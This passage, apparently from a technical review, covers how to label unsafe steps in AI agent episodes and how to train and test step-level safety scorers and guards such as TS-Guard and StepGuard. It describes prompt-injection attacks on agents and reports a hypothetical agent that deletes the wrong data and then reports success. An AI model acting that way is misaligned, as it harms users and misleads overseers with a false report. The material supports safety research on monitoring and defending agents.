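An annotator who knows that the episode ended in a deletion may see gaining write access at step 3 as a warning sign, but most episodes in which the agent gains write access this way end harmlessly. If annotators mark the step as unsafe only when harm followed, the label depends on information that was unavailable to the agent at that step, and the model is trained on contradictory labels for identical prefixes.

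Gu and colleagues try to limit this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna is given the complete episode and proposes the landmarks. A second model is then given only the prefix and the proposed label, and it accepts, revises or rejects the label. It checks for mistakes such as a consent requirement that no policy states, or a purely hypothetical harm. Automatic checks reject labels that refer to future events or quote evidence missing from the prefix.

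Hindsight still helps annotators find which step to examine. An annotator may learn only from the later outage that the agent deleted the wrong data. The annotator then uses the prefix check to judge whether the agent had reason to doubt its choice at the time. If the agent could have verified its choice but didn't, the step was careless whether or not a backup existed.

Evidence that these labels are accurate is limited. Gu and colleagues ranked 14 monitors by how many unsafe episodes they caught in time and by how many they caught at all, and the two rankings were nearly identical. If the annotated last preventable steps had been too early, many correct interventions would have counted as late. The comparison would not reveal steps placed too late, and it does not test the signal or the boundary.

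### Replaying the episode from a step

The developer can label a step using replays instead of an annotator's opinion. The developer restarts the agent many times from the saved states before and after the step and compares how often the runs end in harm. The difference measures how much the step raised the danger. For the skipped backup check, about 20% of the runs started before the step and 60% of those started after it should end in harm.

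About ten replays at each point are enough to detect the gap of 0.40, because the gap is then twice its standard error. Detecting a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 with the same confidence takes about 4,000 replays at each point. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, 100 replays will include no harmful endings about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3,000 replays.

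Longer episodes also take more compute to label. In the software-engineering set-up with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode, 100 replays from every turn would require 6,400 runs. If each run covered half an episode on average, labelling one episode would take about 420 million tokens. If danger only rises during an episode, a developer can avoid most of these runs with a binary search. They test the middle turn, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, finding the step where danger passes 50% after about six tests.

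Replays also hold constant facts that the agent could not see. In the earlier example, the directory has no backup in 60% of runs, but any one saved sandbox either has a backup or lacks one. Replays from just after the deletion command therefore all end the same way, and the estimated danger is 0 or 1. That estimate contains the same hindsight as a careless annotator's label. To get the 0.60 that reflects what the agent knew, the developer must vary the hidden facts between replays.

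Some actions make replay impossible, because a snapshot can restore files and databases but cannot recall an email, reverse a payment or reset another company's service. An accident in live use, such as the PocketOS deletion, usually leaves only a log. Simulated services are a partial substitute. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes simulators built for reinforcement learning as small Python programs, 10,000 of which fit in less than 2.5 gigabytes of memory. Such small simulators would suit replays too, but they give up some realism, so a harm that depends on how the real service behaves may not occur in them.

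### Passing outcomes back through a search tree

A search tree lets steps share replays. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one to train chat models to reason about the safety of a request before answering. Each node is a reasoning step. The search samples several possible next steps, continues from them to a final answer, scores the answer, and passes the score back to every step on the path. A step's value therefore reflects the scores of the answers it led to.

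The model rates its own final answers for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, each from −1 to 1. The reward is

R = S · H + 2S = S(H + 2)

Since H + 2 is always positive, every safe answer scores above every unsafe one. A fully safe and helpful answer gets 3, and a safe but unhelpful refusal gets 1. A harmful answer gets −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is detailed and effective.

Zhang and colleagues then paired steps that followed the same earlier reasoning but had clearly different values, and trained the model to prefer the better one. They also used the trees to train a process reward model. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.88 on StrongReject, 0.15 above the best alternative. StrongReject tests resistance to attempts to bypass safety training. The score reflects the whole training procedure, including earlier fine-tuning on reasoning examples, so it does not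 measure the accuracy of the step values.

The method is easier to apply to chat than to tool use, because the search can abandon a line of reasoning without consequences, whereas a tool call may change the environment. Zhang and colleagues also chose many prompts because they were harmful, so unsafe answers were not rare. If the risk of harm were 1 in 1,000 and the label were yes-or-no, most branches would end harmlessly and their steps would have equal safety values. A graded safety score would distinguish those steps earlier, but only if the model that assigns it can detect a near miss.

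### Inferring the decisive step from failures alone

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026) look for the decisive step, the earliest one that introduced the error behind a failure. They start from episodes known to have failed but without step labels.

The SOAP method runs each step through a language model, without retraining it, and averages the model's hidden states over the step's tokens. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then finds the main directions in which these averages vary across the failed episodes. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed episode, so a well-chosen band of these directions describes ordinary behaviour. A step that fits this band poorly gets a high error score, S.

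The highest score often belongs to a later step. Once an agent has made a mistake, it may produce error messages and failed retries that look worse than the mistake itself. SOAP therefore passes some of the later scores back, using the model's attention, which shows how strongly a later step draws on each earlier one:

final score of step i = S_i + γ · (attention-weighted average of the later steps' scores)

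For example, suppose steps 4, 5 and 6 have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and γ = 0.6. Step 5 attends to step 4 with weight 0.8, and step 6 attends to steps 4 and 5 with weights 0.2 and 0.7. The final score is then 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.98 for step 4 and 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.94 for step 5. The skipped check at step 4 now gets more blame than the deletion at step 5.

Across five sets of failed episodes and two language models, SOAP found the exact decisive step in 23% to 65% of cases. With the same models, it beat every other method tested. Accuracy was highest on a set with many very short episodes, which have fewer steps to choose from, and was 29% to 34% on a set that averaged 52 turns per episode. On one set with at most ten turns per episode, passing scores back raised accuracy from 39% to 48%.

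Building the reference takes little data. With only 6 to 12 failed episodes, accuracy mostly stayed within four points of the full result. SOAP also worked about as well with newly generated episodes that mixed successes and failures (47% against 48% in one comparison), which suggests that the reference mainly captures ordinary behaviour. The method still needs some step labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose its settings on a separate fifth of the step-labelled episodes.

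These tests all cover failed tasks, and harm may look different. A harmful deletion command or sharing link can be ordinary in form, so a method that looks for unusual steps could miss it. Even at 48% accuracy, penalising only the top-ranked step would punish the wrong step in about half of all episodes.

### Noticing harm and finding its source

Annotators and models agree that an episode is unsafe much more often than they agree on why. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent episodes averaging nine turns, of which 497 are unsafe. GPT-5.4 detected the unsafe episodes with an F1 score of 76.7%, but named the correct source of the risk in only 33.6% of them.

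The two figures are not directly comparable. The source is one of eight categories, such as a malicious user instruction or corrupted tool feedback, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. But three human annotators did far better on the same question, matching the final source labels in 84.7% of their judgements on 50 unsafe episodes.

The same difference appeared when five reviewers checked the whole benchmark. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict in 5 episodes but corrected 165 detailed labels across 129 unsafe episodes. In some episodes, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. GPT-5.4 judged 96% of a subset of these correctly, so its difficulty identifying sources is not simply a failure to notice delayed harm.

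Training narrows the gap. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports 75.2% on risk sources for a specially trained 4-billion-parameter model. Its training episodes came from an extension of the process that generated the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with similar episodes. The same model identified how the agent failed in only 27.5% of cases. Human annotators also agreed less often on that question, at 67.3%.

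ATBench requires models to give a category and has no step labels, so it does not measure how well they locate the unsafe step. It does show, however, that a high score for detecting unsafe episodes is weak evidence that a model can label their steps.

### Choosing a labelling method

Replay is the most direct way to check whether a suspected step raised the danger. It suits a sandbox that can return to an earlier state, provided that harm is reasonably likely to follow from the steps being checked. When harm is rare, a developer can have an annotator or SOAP pick out a few suspicious steps, then run all the replays from those steps.

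Accidents in live systems and irreversible actions need an annotator. A language model can propose labels for many episodes, but a second reader should check each label against the prefix alone, and people should review a sample. When harm builds up over several steps, the contributing steps should also be recorded, because a label on only the last step would not show how the danger arose.

SOAP is most useful for sorting collections of failed logs that are too large for people to read. Before relying on it to label harmful episodes, a developer should test it on some whose unsafe step is already known. Copied labels are appropriate only for forecasting danger.

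Developers who generate their own training episodes can know in advance which step is unsafe. Gu and colleagues pair each unsafe episode they generate with a safe one that has the same goal and prefix but differs in one permission, recipient, source of information or action. If the two versions of the disk-space task differ only in whether the agent runs the backup check, the label belongs at step 4.

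## Training and testing a safety process reward model

Once a developer has step labels, training a model to predict them is routine, but it is harder to show that its scores are good enough to train an agent on. Developers mostly build step-level scorers as guards, which block or correct an agent's actions while it runs, and a scorer that works well as a guard can still be unsuitable as a source of reward.

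### Inputs, outputs and losses

The scorer reads the user's request, the prefix, the agent's proposed tool call and, where available, the tool descriptions. It scores the call before the tool runs, so the tool's output cannot influence the score.

The output can take three forms:

- A probability p that the step is unsafe. With a label y of 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. For an unsafe step, the loss is 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1.
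- A class, such as safe, controversial or unsafe. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
- A written judgement, in which the model explains its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Developers can train it to imitate example judgements word by word, reward it for verdicts that match the labels, or do both.

A written judgement is easier for people to check, but a training reward has to be a number. The developer could use the probability that the model gives to the word "unsafe", but by then the model's reasoning has already settled the verdict. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that its trained guard was much more certain at the verdict than in the reasoning leading up to it. Sampling several judgements and averaging the verdicts should therefore give a better measure of the model's uncertainty, though it takes several times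 as much compute.

### A verdict and a forecast at step 3

At step 3 of the disk-space example, the agent gains write access to the production volume. Judging the step itself and predicting how the episode will end can give different scores here. Suppose C records only lost data. The table shows the correct scores for the current agent and for a later version that has learned to always check for a backup.

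| Did the operator authorise write access? | Agent's later behaviour | Verdict on step 3 | Forecast after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Skips the check a third of the time | 0 | 0.20 |
| No | Skips the check a third of the time | 1 | 0.20 |
| Yes | Always checks | 0 | 0 |
| No | Always checks | 1 | 0 |

The verdict depends on the operator's permission, while the forecast depends on how the agent tends to behave, so only the forecaster needs retraining as the agent changes. Before testing a score, a developer must know whether it is a verdict or a forecast. For example, a score of 0.20 at step 3 is a perfect forecast in the first row, but the correct verdict is 0.

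### TS-Guard

*ToolSafe* (January 2026) introduced TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates a short written analysis, followed by verdicts on whether the user's request is malicious and whether an attack caused the proposed action. It also rates the action's harmfulness as 0, 0.5 or 1.

Mou and colleagues trained the reward model on 2,193 labelled steps and tested it on 7,188. The steps come from existing collections of agent tasks, and the labelling rules vary by collection. For AgentHarm, which consists of harmful user requests and harmless counterparts, a call to a harmful tool gets 1 and every other call made for a harmful request gets 0.5, so even a plain web search can get 0.5. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), the label depends on whether the tool is on a list of attack tools. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent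 reads. A call in AgentDojo is labelled unsafe if it serves the attacker's task and changes the environment.

The guard learned through GRPO, with 16 sampled judgements per step and this reward:

r = 1 − ⅓[wrong about the request] − ⅓[wrong about the attack] − ⅓[wrong harm rating]

A guard that misjudges the action itself can still receive two thirds of the reward. Even so, rewarding the answers to all three questions gave higher F1 scores and fewer false alarms than rewarding the harm rating alone.

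The table gives F1 scores with a rating of 0.5 counted as unsafe.

| Test steps | GPT-4o | TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 84.8 | 90.2 |
| ASB | 63.0 | 94.8 |
| AgentDojo | 56.6 | 86.2 |

The ASB result is the least surprising, because TS-Guard was trained on three of ASB's ten domains and these steps come from the other seven. The AgentDojo result is more informative, but it depends on how the middle rating, 0.5, is counted. TS-Guard caught 89.5% of unsafe AgentDojo steps when 0.5 counted as unsafe and 52.8% when it counted as safe, so it gave 0.5 to about 37% of the plainly unsafe steps. If the penalty were proportional to the rating, those steps would be penalised no more than a web search made for a harmful request.

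Mou and colleagues also used TS-Guard to advise a running agent. Its feedback cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo from 56.2% to 1.2%, while the agent's completion of legitimate tasks rose from 26.9% to 42.8%. The feedback worked better with its written explanation. In ASB's tests of injected tool output, attacks on a different agent succeeded 7.0% of the time when it received the whole judgement and 26.0% when it received only the rating, which is all a numerical reward would carry.

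### StepGuard

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters that learns from matched episodes. A language model plans and simulates an episode with exactly one unsafe decision. Two safe episodes keep everything before that decision, but in one the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it recognises the risk and finds a safe way to continue. A fourth episode uses the same tools for a task that involves no risk, so that the guard does not learn to treat a tool's name as proof of danger.

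This process produced 10,815 records, 63% of them involving prompt injection hidden in content that the agent reads. From these, Zheng and colleagues drew 3,000 examples for imitation and 4,000 for reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases overall. The reward was

r = ½[verdict correct] + ½[verdict and risk category both correct]

Unlike TS-Guard, StepGuard earns nothing for naming the right risk if its verdict is wrong.

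After imitation training, the guard was too suspicious, with 69.3% accuracy on safe examples and 91.1% on unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues corrected this with Balance-GRPO, which multiplies each advantage by two weights:

A′ = c · ω · A

The weight c compensates for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. It equals the batch size divided by twice the number of examples with the same label, kept within set limits. In a batch with 75 safe and 25 unsafe examples, c would be 0.67 for the safe ones and 2 for the unsafe ones. The weight ω is 1 for the class the guard judges more accurately and 1 + λ × gap for the other, where the gap is the amount by which the difference in accuracy exceeds a chosen target. The factor λ sets the strength of this correction and is unrelated to bootstrapping. With λ = 1 and a target of zero, the gap after imitation training would give safe examples an ω of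 about 1.22. Neither weight has any effect on an example whose sampled judgements all earn the same reward, because its advantages are already zero.

| Training | Accuracy on safe examples | Accuracy on unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Then GRPO | 75.3 | 88.3 |
| Then GRPO with fixed class weights | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Then Balance-GRPO | 78.4 | 86.4 |

Compared with plain GRPO, Balance-GRPO gained 3.1 points on safe examples and lost 1.9 on unsafe ones. This shift had a larger effect on a running agent's completion of legitimate tasks, which rose from 85.3% to 90.7% in AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 66.7% in AgentDyn, a related test with more open-ended tasks. Attacks succeeded only 0.3 points more often in each test.

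False alarms would be a bigger problem in a training reward. On AgentDojo steps, StepGuard's accuracy was 95.7% and its F1 score was 93.0%. Together with the numbers of safe and unsafe steps, these figures imply that it caught about 99% of the unsafe steps and flagged about 6% of the safe ones. If an agent ran 1,000 episodes of 50 steps each, and 100 of those 50,000 steps were unsafe, a guard with the same error rates would correctly flag about 99 steps and wrongly flag nearly 3,000. Some of those errors would cancel out in training, but if the guard consistently flagged one kind of safe action, the agent would learn to avoid it.

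Scoring every step is also slow. StepGuard took 0.6 seconds and about 196 tokens per judgement. A batch of 128 episodes with 64 steps each needs 8,192 judgements, which would take about 82 minutes if the guard made them one at a time. Running them in parallel would reduce that time, but sampling several judgements per step would increase it.

### A reward for the guard is not a reward for the agent

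Both guards learned by reinforcement learning, but the rewards above are for labeling actions correctly. When an agent proposes to delete the wrong data, the guard receives full reward for labeling the action unsafe. The agent's own training plays no part in the calculation, so the guards' rewards are not examples of safety rewards in agent training.

Neither experiment changed the agent's parameters. Mou and colleagues trained their guard separately from the agents it protects and left joint training to future work. Zheng and colleagues present guards as a way to make an agent safer without retraining it. The results are therefore evidence that models can learn to judge steps, but they do not test whether agents can learn from those judgements.

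### Forecasts trained with temporal differences

A process reward model can also forecast the outcome, using the same kind of bootstrapped targets as a cost value head. The main difference is that it scores a proposed action together with its prefix. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model to predict task success. It calls the predicted chance of success after an action the action's promise, and the change in promise since the previous action its progress.

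The model minimises errors in both:

loss = ½(error in promise)² + β(error in progress)²

Xi and colleagues set β to 1. The second term, which measures progress, matters when a developer uses changes in the forecast as reward. To apply this to danger, suppose the correct forecasts after steps 3 and 4 are 0.20 and 0.60. One model predicts 0.25 and 0.65, and another predicts 0.25 and 0.55. Every forecast is off by 0.05, but only the first model gets the rise of 0.40 right. The progress term penalises the second model, which predicts a rise of 0.30.

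This definition of progress assumes that an action fully determines what the environment does next. If a tool's reply reveals a hidden fact, such as a missing backup, the definition attributes the resulting rise in danger to the agent's next action, even if that action is an honest report of the loss. As with a cost value head, a separate estimate after each tool reply would avoid this.

Xi and colleagues tested the model mainly by using it to guide a search among possible actions. With a 3-billion-parameter agent on simulated shopping tasks, the widest search succeeded in 76.0% of tasks, compared with 54.5% when guided by a model trained to give every step its episode's final reward. In a shorter experiment, they used the step scores as rewards in PPO training on two other tasks and found steadier and larger gains than with the other reward models. The scores in this experiment measured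 task success rather than safety.

They also report that their targets worked better than replay labels and needed about half as many sampled tokens or fewer on the agent tasks. This comparison provides little evidence about harm, because their replay method labelled an action 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeded. If the same rule were applied to harm, an action that leads to harm 20% of the time would be labelled 1 in 97% of cases (1 − 0.8^16). A fairer replay label would be the share of continuations that end in harm.

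In mathematics, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, trained a process reward model on the rewards over the next n steps plus its own prediction after them:

target = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1)r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V_{t+n}, limited to the range 0 to 1

Because the target is bounded, they can treat it as a probability and use cross-entropy. They emphasise that the resulting scores are smoother, with an average TD error of 0.174, compared with 0.281 for a conventional process reward model. But smoothness is a doubtful goal for a safety score. The true danger in the disk-space example jumps by 0.40 at step 4 and again at step 5, and a model that smoothed out those jumps would make it less clear which steps caused the danger.

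*TDRM* also used the scores in reinforcement learning, but it used only one score per answer, taken just before the end, and combined it with a check of the final answer, so it did not test dense reward. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on this combination averaged 47.6, compared with 44.9 for the answer check alone. Training a smaller model on a conventional process reward model's score alone reduced its average from 11.0 to 0.0.

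### Scores taken from the policy itself

Some methods obtain step scores without training a separate judge. Reinforcement learning makes some actions more likely and others less likely, so comparing a model before and after training reveals which actions the training favoured. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, call this comparison the progress advantage:

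A(s, a) = β log[π*(a | s) ÷ π_ref(a | s)]

Here π* is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference policy that training started from, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each action's probability under π_ref by exp(A/β), so taking logarithms gives the advantage, A. The formula holds even when tools respond unpredictably, but only if training reached the optimum and the reference policy is the right one.

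Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight attempts at a task. Across four benchmarks, this raised a Qwen model's average success rate from 54.7% for a typical attempt to 62.1%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 33.1% to 38.8%. On AgentDojo, one of the four, they measured task success, not resistance to attacks. They chose how to combine token scores separately for each use, although a single fixed choice also beat the alternatives.

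The formula recovers the advantage for whatever reward the model was trained on. Suppose the reference policy skips the backup check a third of the time, and training for quick task completion raises that rate to 60%. With β = 1, skipping the check gets a score of log(0.60 ÷ 0.33), or +0.59, and running it gets −0.51. These scores correctly reflect what training rewarded, but using them as a safety reward would make the agent more reckless.

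The method in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, called iStar, trains a second language model alongside the agent. It takes pairs of episodes on the same task, one better than the other, and adjusts the second model to make the better episode more likely relative to the agent's previous version. Each step's score is again a log-ratio, this time between the second model and the previous agent. The predicted probability that episode 1 is better than episode 2 is

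σ(sum of step scores in episode 1 − sum of step scores in episode 2)

where σ is the logistic function.

A single comparison between two episodes constrains only the sum of the step scores in each, so a model could fit it by assigning the whole difference to the last step. The model learns which steps should get the credit only when similar steps recur in many better or worse episodes.

iStar did train agents successfully. Added to a standard algorithm, it raised success from 77.4% to 86.5% in simulated shopping and from 86.3% to 91.7% in a visual version of Sokoban. Sokoban's irreversible pushes make it the closer analogy to harm, but a bad push there also makes the agent fail the task. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that such agents may pursue success at the expense of safety.

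In the disk-space example, deleting the wrong data still frees space, so a test that checks free space would pass, and a score learned from that test would rate step 5 as progress. Scores learned from task reward are likely to track safety only when harm also causes the task to fail.

A developer could instead rank iStar's pairs by the harm label, but when harm is rare, few of iStar's eight-episode groups would include a harmful episode to compare with the rest.

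### Testing on prefixes that stop before the harm

A scorer that rewards the agent at step 4 must score that step without seeing steps 5 and 6. Tests on complete episodes do not measure this ability, because the later steps may show the damage.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, built a benchmark of 596 episodes, averaging 24 steps, in which any danger comes from the agent's own mistakes rather than an attack. In one, the agent invents a hotel's address after a lookup fails. On the synthetic episodes, which make up most of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an average F1 of 80.3 for deciding whether a complete episode was risky. It scored 45.9 when it also had to find the risky steps and identify which of five kinds of mistake each involved, and 36.1 with twelve finer categories.

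Even these lower scores come from a test that is more lenient than training would be. Wang and colleagues accept an answer within three steps of the correct one, which allows a window of seven steps in an episode of 24. In training, a penalty three steps away from the mistake would penalize the wrong action. The benchmark also leaves out ambiguous cases, because it keeps only synthetic episodes that all three annotators accepted. Wang and colleagues also built truncated episodes to approximate live monitoring, which is closer to what a reward model faces.

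To test a scorer before using it in training, a developer can cut each unsafe episode just before and just after the agent proposes its first unsafe action. A verdict should be low at the earlier cut and high at the later one, though a forecast may already be above zero at the earlier cut. The test set also needs safe episodes cut at similar lengths, or the scorer could do well by treating long prefixes as dangerous.

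F1 is the wrong measure for forecasts on such prefixes. After step 3 the true danger is 0.20, so a perfect forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 would always predict "no harm", miss every harmful episode, and get an F1 score of zero.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. If the score is a forecast, about 20% of the prefixes scored around 0.20 should lead to harm. If it is a verdict, careful annotators should judge about 20% of the steps scored 0.20 to be unsafe. Accuracy and F1, the main measures for TS-Guard and StepGuard, do not test calibration.

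Low scores are the hardest to check because harm is rare. With 1,000 independent episodes, the standard error for a danger of 0.001 is as large as the danger. Prefixes from the same episode share an outcome, so they do not count as independent observations.

Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps inflates the scores. If the scorer is otherwise calibrated, the developer can correct this by converting each score to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying by the real odds of an unsafe step, and converting the result back to a probability. If 1% of real steps are unsafe, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.01, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.08 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.50. Without this correction, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.90 for a kind of action that is safe 92% of the time.

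The developer should also score the same step repeatedly to check that the verdict is stable. Zheng and colleagues found that guards tended to be least stable on the class they judged least accurately. TS-Guard's verdicts flipped on 8.6% of unsafe examples but only 0.7% of safe ones. An agent trained on such a score would be penalised inconsistently for unsafe actions.

### Matched safe and unsafe actions

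A scorer can reach high accuracy by recognising dangerous situations without judging what the agent does in them. In Mou and colleagues' AgentDojo test, GPT-4o caught every unsafe step, but its overall accuracy was 55.7% because it also flagged about 62% of the safe steps. Mou and colleagues attribute such false alarms to injected instructions in the history, which can trigger a warning even when the agent ignores them.

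For training, the difference between the scores of actions available at the same point matters most. If the scorer gives 0.9 to every action after an injection, its scores don't favor ignoring the injection over obeying it. A developer should therefore test on pairs with the same prefix and different actions. Other pairs should keep the action the same and change one fact in the prefix that determines whether it is safe, such as whether the operator permitted it. The developer should measure how often the unsafe version gets the higher score, and by how much.

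StepGuard's generator produces pairs of this kind for training, but the test pairs should come from a different source, since a scorer can learn patterns specific to one generator. Zheng and colleagues partly met this need by testing on 100 complete episodes from an unrelated agent, all checked by people. In a quarter of them, the agent encountered an attack but did not carry it out. StepGuard judged 82% of the 100 episodes correctly. TS-Guard judged 56% correctly, barely better than chance, since half the episodes were unsafe. TS-Guard was built to judge single steps, which may explain part of its poor result on complete episodes.

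### Unfamiliar tools

Tool names can reveal the safety label. One attack tool in ASB is called "DestructiveMaintenance", and because ASB's labels depend on which tool the agent calls, a scorer could do well by memorising suspicious names and descriptions. An agent trained with that scorer would learn to avoid those tools, even when the task legitimately requires them, and to trust dangerous tools with harmless names.

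Including harmless uses of the same tools in training raised the F1 of an early version of StepGuard on AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the model without the training episodes whose tools closely resembled those in the test benchmarks. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so familiarity with the test tools does not explain the results, but accuracy on AgentHarm steps alone fell from 73.8% to 71.4%.

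To test whether a model can recognize new kinds of risk, Zheng and colleagues trained one version on only two sources of risk and tested it on six others. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the untrained model. However, the test episodes all came from a single benchmark. A developer can test generalization further by renaming the tools, rewording their descriptions, and reserving a set of tools for testing only.

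### Accurate forecasts and safer agents

A scorer could pass most of these tests and still fail to make an agent safer. ShieldAgent-THU, an earlier guard model, caught 97% of unsafe AgentDojo steps in recorded episodes. As a live guard, it cut successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 56.2% to 1.4% in Mou and colleagues' experiments, but only from 25.1% to 18.1% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, which used a different agent and set-up. The way an agent uses a guard's verdict also matters. With TS-Guard, stopping the GPT-4o agent at the first warning and giving it feedback both kept successful attacks to about 1%, but the agent completed 20.8% of legitimate tasks when stopped and 42.8% when given feedback.

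Forecast accuracy is an especially weak acceptance test because much of it can come from identifying which tasks are risky. Suppose 10% of tasks end in harm 20% of the time and the rest never do. A forecaster that only distinguishes risky tasks from safe ones would rank a random harmful episode above a random harmless one 96% of the time, counting ties as half. But it would give every action within a task the same score, so the agent could not learn from the scores which actions are safer.

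In a more direct test, the developer restores a saved prefix, asks the agent for several possible next steps, carries out the one with the best safety score, and compares the harm rate with that of a random choice. Before step 4 of the disk-space task, the agent skips the backup check a third of the time. Four independent proposals would all skip it only once in 81 cases, so a good scorer would reduce the danger from 0.20 to about 0.007. The forecaster that uses only the type of task would leave it at 0.20, because it scores all four proposals the same. This test is still easier than training, in which the agent can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

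The developer has to measure task completion alongside harm, because a scorer can also reduce harm by favouring actions that achieve nothing. On AgentHarm, ShieldAgent-THU reduced the agent's malicious behaviour score from 22.8 to 1.3, the best result among the guards Zheng and colleagues tested, but it also cut the completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 18.7%.

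## Turning step scores into rewards and advantages

A step score affects the agent only after the developer converts it into a reward or an advantage. The same danger estimates can train very different behaviour depending on how they are converted, even when every estimate is accurate.

### Penalising the level, the rise or the worst step

The table shows three penalty rules applied to the disk-space episode. The first penalizes the agent for the danger estimate after every step, the second for the change in the estimate, and the third only for the highest estimate in the episode.

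| Step | Action | Level after the step | Rise over the step | Highest level only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists disk usage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens a directory | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | Gains write access to production | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | Skips the backup check | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | Deletes the wrong data | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Reports success | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

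Under the level rule, the total penalty for one deletion is 2.85, because every step's estimate refers to the same harm and the rule adds them all together. After the deletion, each further step adds a penalty of 1.00, which discourages the agent from staying to report the loss. The increases in the estimate total 0.98, which is the harm label minus the opening estimate.

The level rule also penalises longer episodes. Suppose a harmless episode has 40 steps and the estimate stays at 0.03 throughout. The levels add up to 1.2, which is more than the harm label, while the rises add up to 0. (If the label of 0 replaces the last estimate, the totals become 1.17 and −0.03.) A harmless episode of 96 such steps would be penalised more than the six-step deletion. An agent trained this way learns to finish quickly, even if a slower route is just as safe. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes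 the opposite problem, where repeating a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes.

Penalising the level is sound when each score refers to a separate event. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) trains a controller for blood glucose and subtracts the predicted risk of low blood sugar at the next step from its reward. If that risk were 0.03 at each of 40 steps, the expected number of low readings would be 1.2. The verdicts of a safety process reward model also refer to separate events, since two unsafe steps are two violations. But small scores on safe steps add up, so a developer should penalise only the part of a verdict above a threshold. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) used such a threshold on the step scores of mathematics answers, and separately tried differences between neighbouring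 scores. Both methods limited the total reward that a model could collect by repeating itself.

The reward has to count decreases in estimated danger as well as increases. If the developer counted only increases, an estimate that alternated between 0.03 and 0.05 for 40 steps would add up to a penalty of 0.40, and the agent would get no reward for running the backup check, which removes a danger of 0.20.

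Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, use signed changes in scores to reward a language-model agent that practises dementia care with a simulated patient. The reward for each turn is the fall in the patient's distress and resistance, each scored from 0 to 3. Most of these conversations begin with a distressed patient, so penalising the scores themselves would penalise the agent for distress it didn't cause. The same problem would arise for an agent that starts work on a server with no backups.

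### Shaping that leaves the objective unchanged

Signed changes also have a theoretical advantage. In potential-based reward shaping, the developer assigns every prefix a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t to the reward at step t. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum of the rewards. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that if the potential is zero after the last step, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the discount in the shaping term must also match the discount in the return.

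For danger, the potential is −ηV_t, where η is the safety weight. With V_{T+1} = 0 and a penalty of ηC at the end, the safety reward for the whole episode is

−ηC − η(V_{T+1} − V_1) = −η(C − V_1)

The agent cannot influence V_1, which depends only on the task it receives, so it can gain only by avoiding harm. This holds even if the intermediate estimates are wrong. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes this its main argument for potentials. Inaccurate scores from a language model can change which policy is best if a developer adds them directly as rewards, but not if they are used as a potential.

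The guarantee applies to the best policy under the full return, not to an update that uses only the rise over a single step. It also does not ensure that training will find the best policy. In a gridworld test of safe reinforcement learning, *RECREG* (2026) reports that one form of potential-based shaping made learning slightly less stable and kept the agent from reaching the best result.

Some developers want to change the objective. *AtlasVA* (2026), a method for agents that work from images, uses a potential for progress but adds a danger penalty that deliberately breaks the rule, so that the agent prefers safer routes to hazardous shortcuts. This makes sense if the task reward omits harm, but if C is already in the objective, increasing η has the same effect and is more transparent.

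### Counting the same danger twice

A danger estimate can serve as a baseline for the observed cost C or as part of the reward. Before step 4, the estimate V_4 is 0.20. If the agent skips the backup check, harm follows 60% of the time, so C − V_4 averages 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. If it runs the check, the average is −0.20. The baseline is the same for both actions, so the 0.60 gap between the averages comes entirely from observed outcomes.

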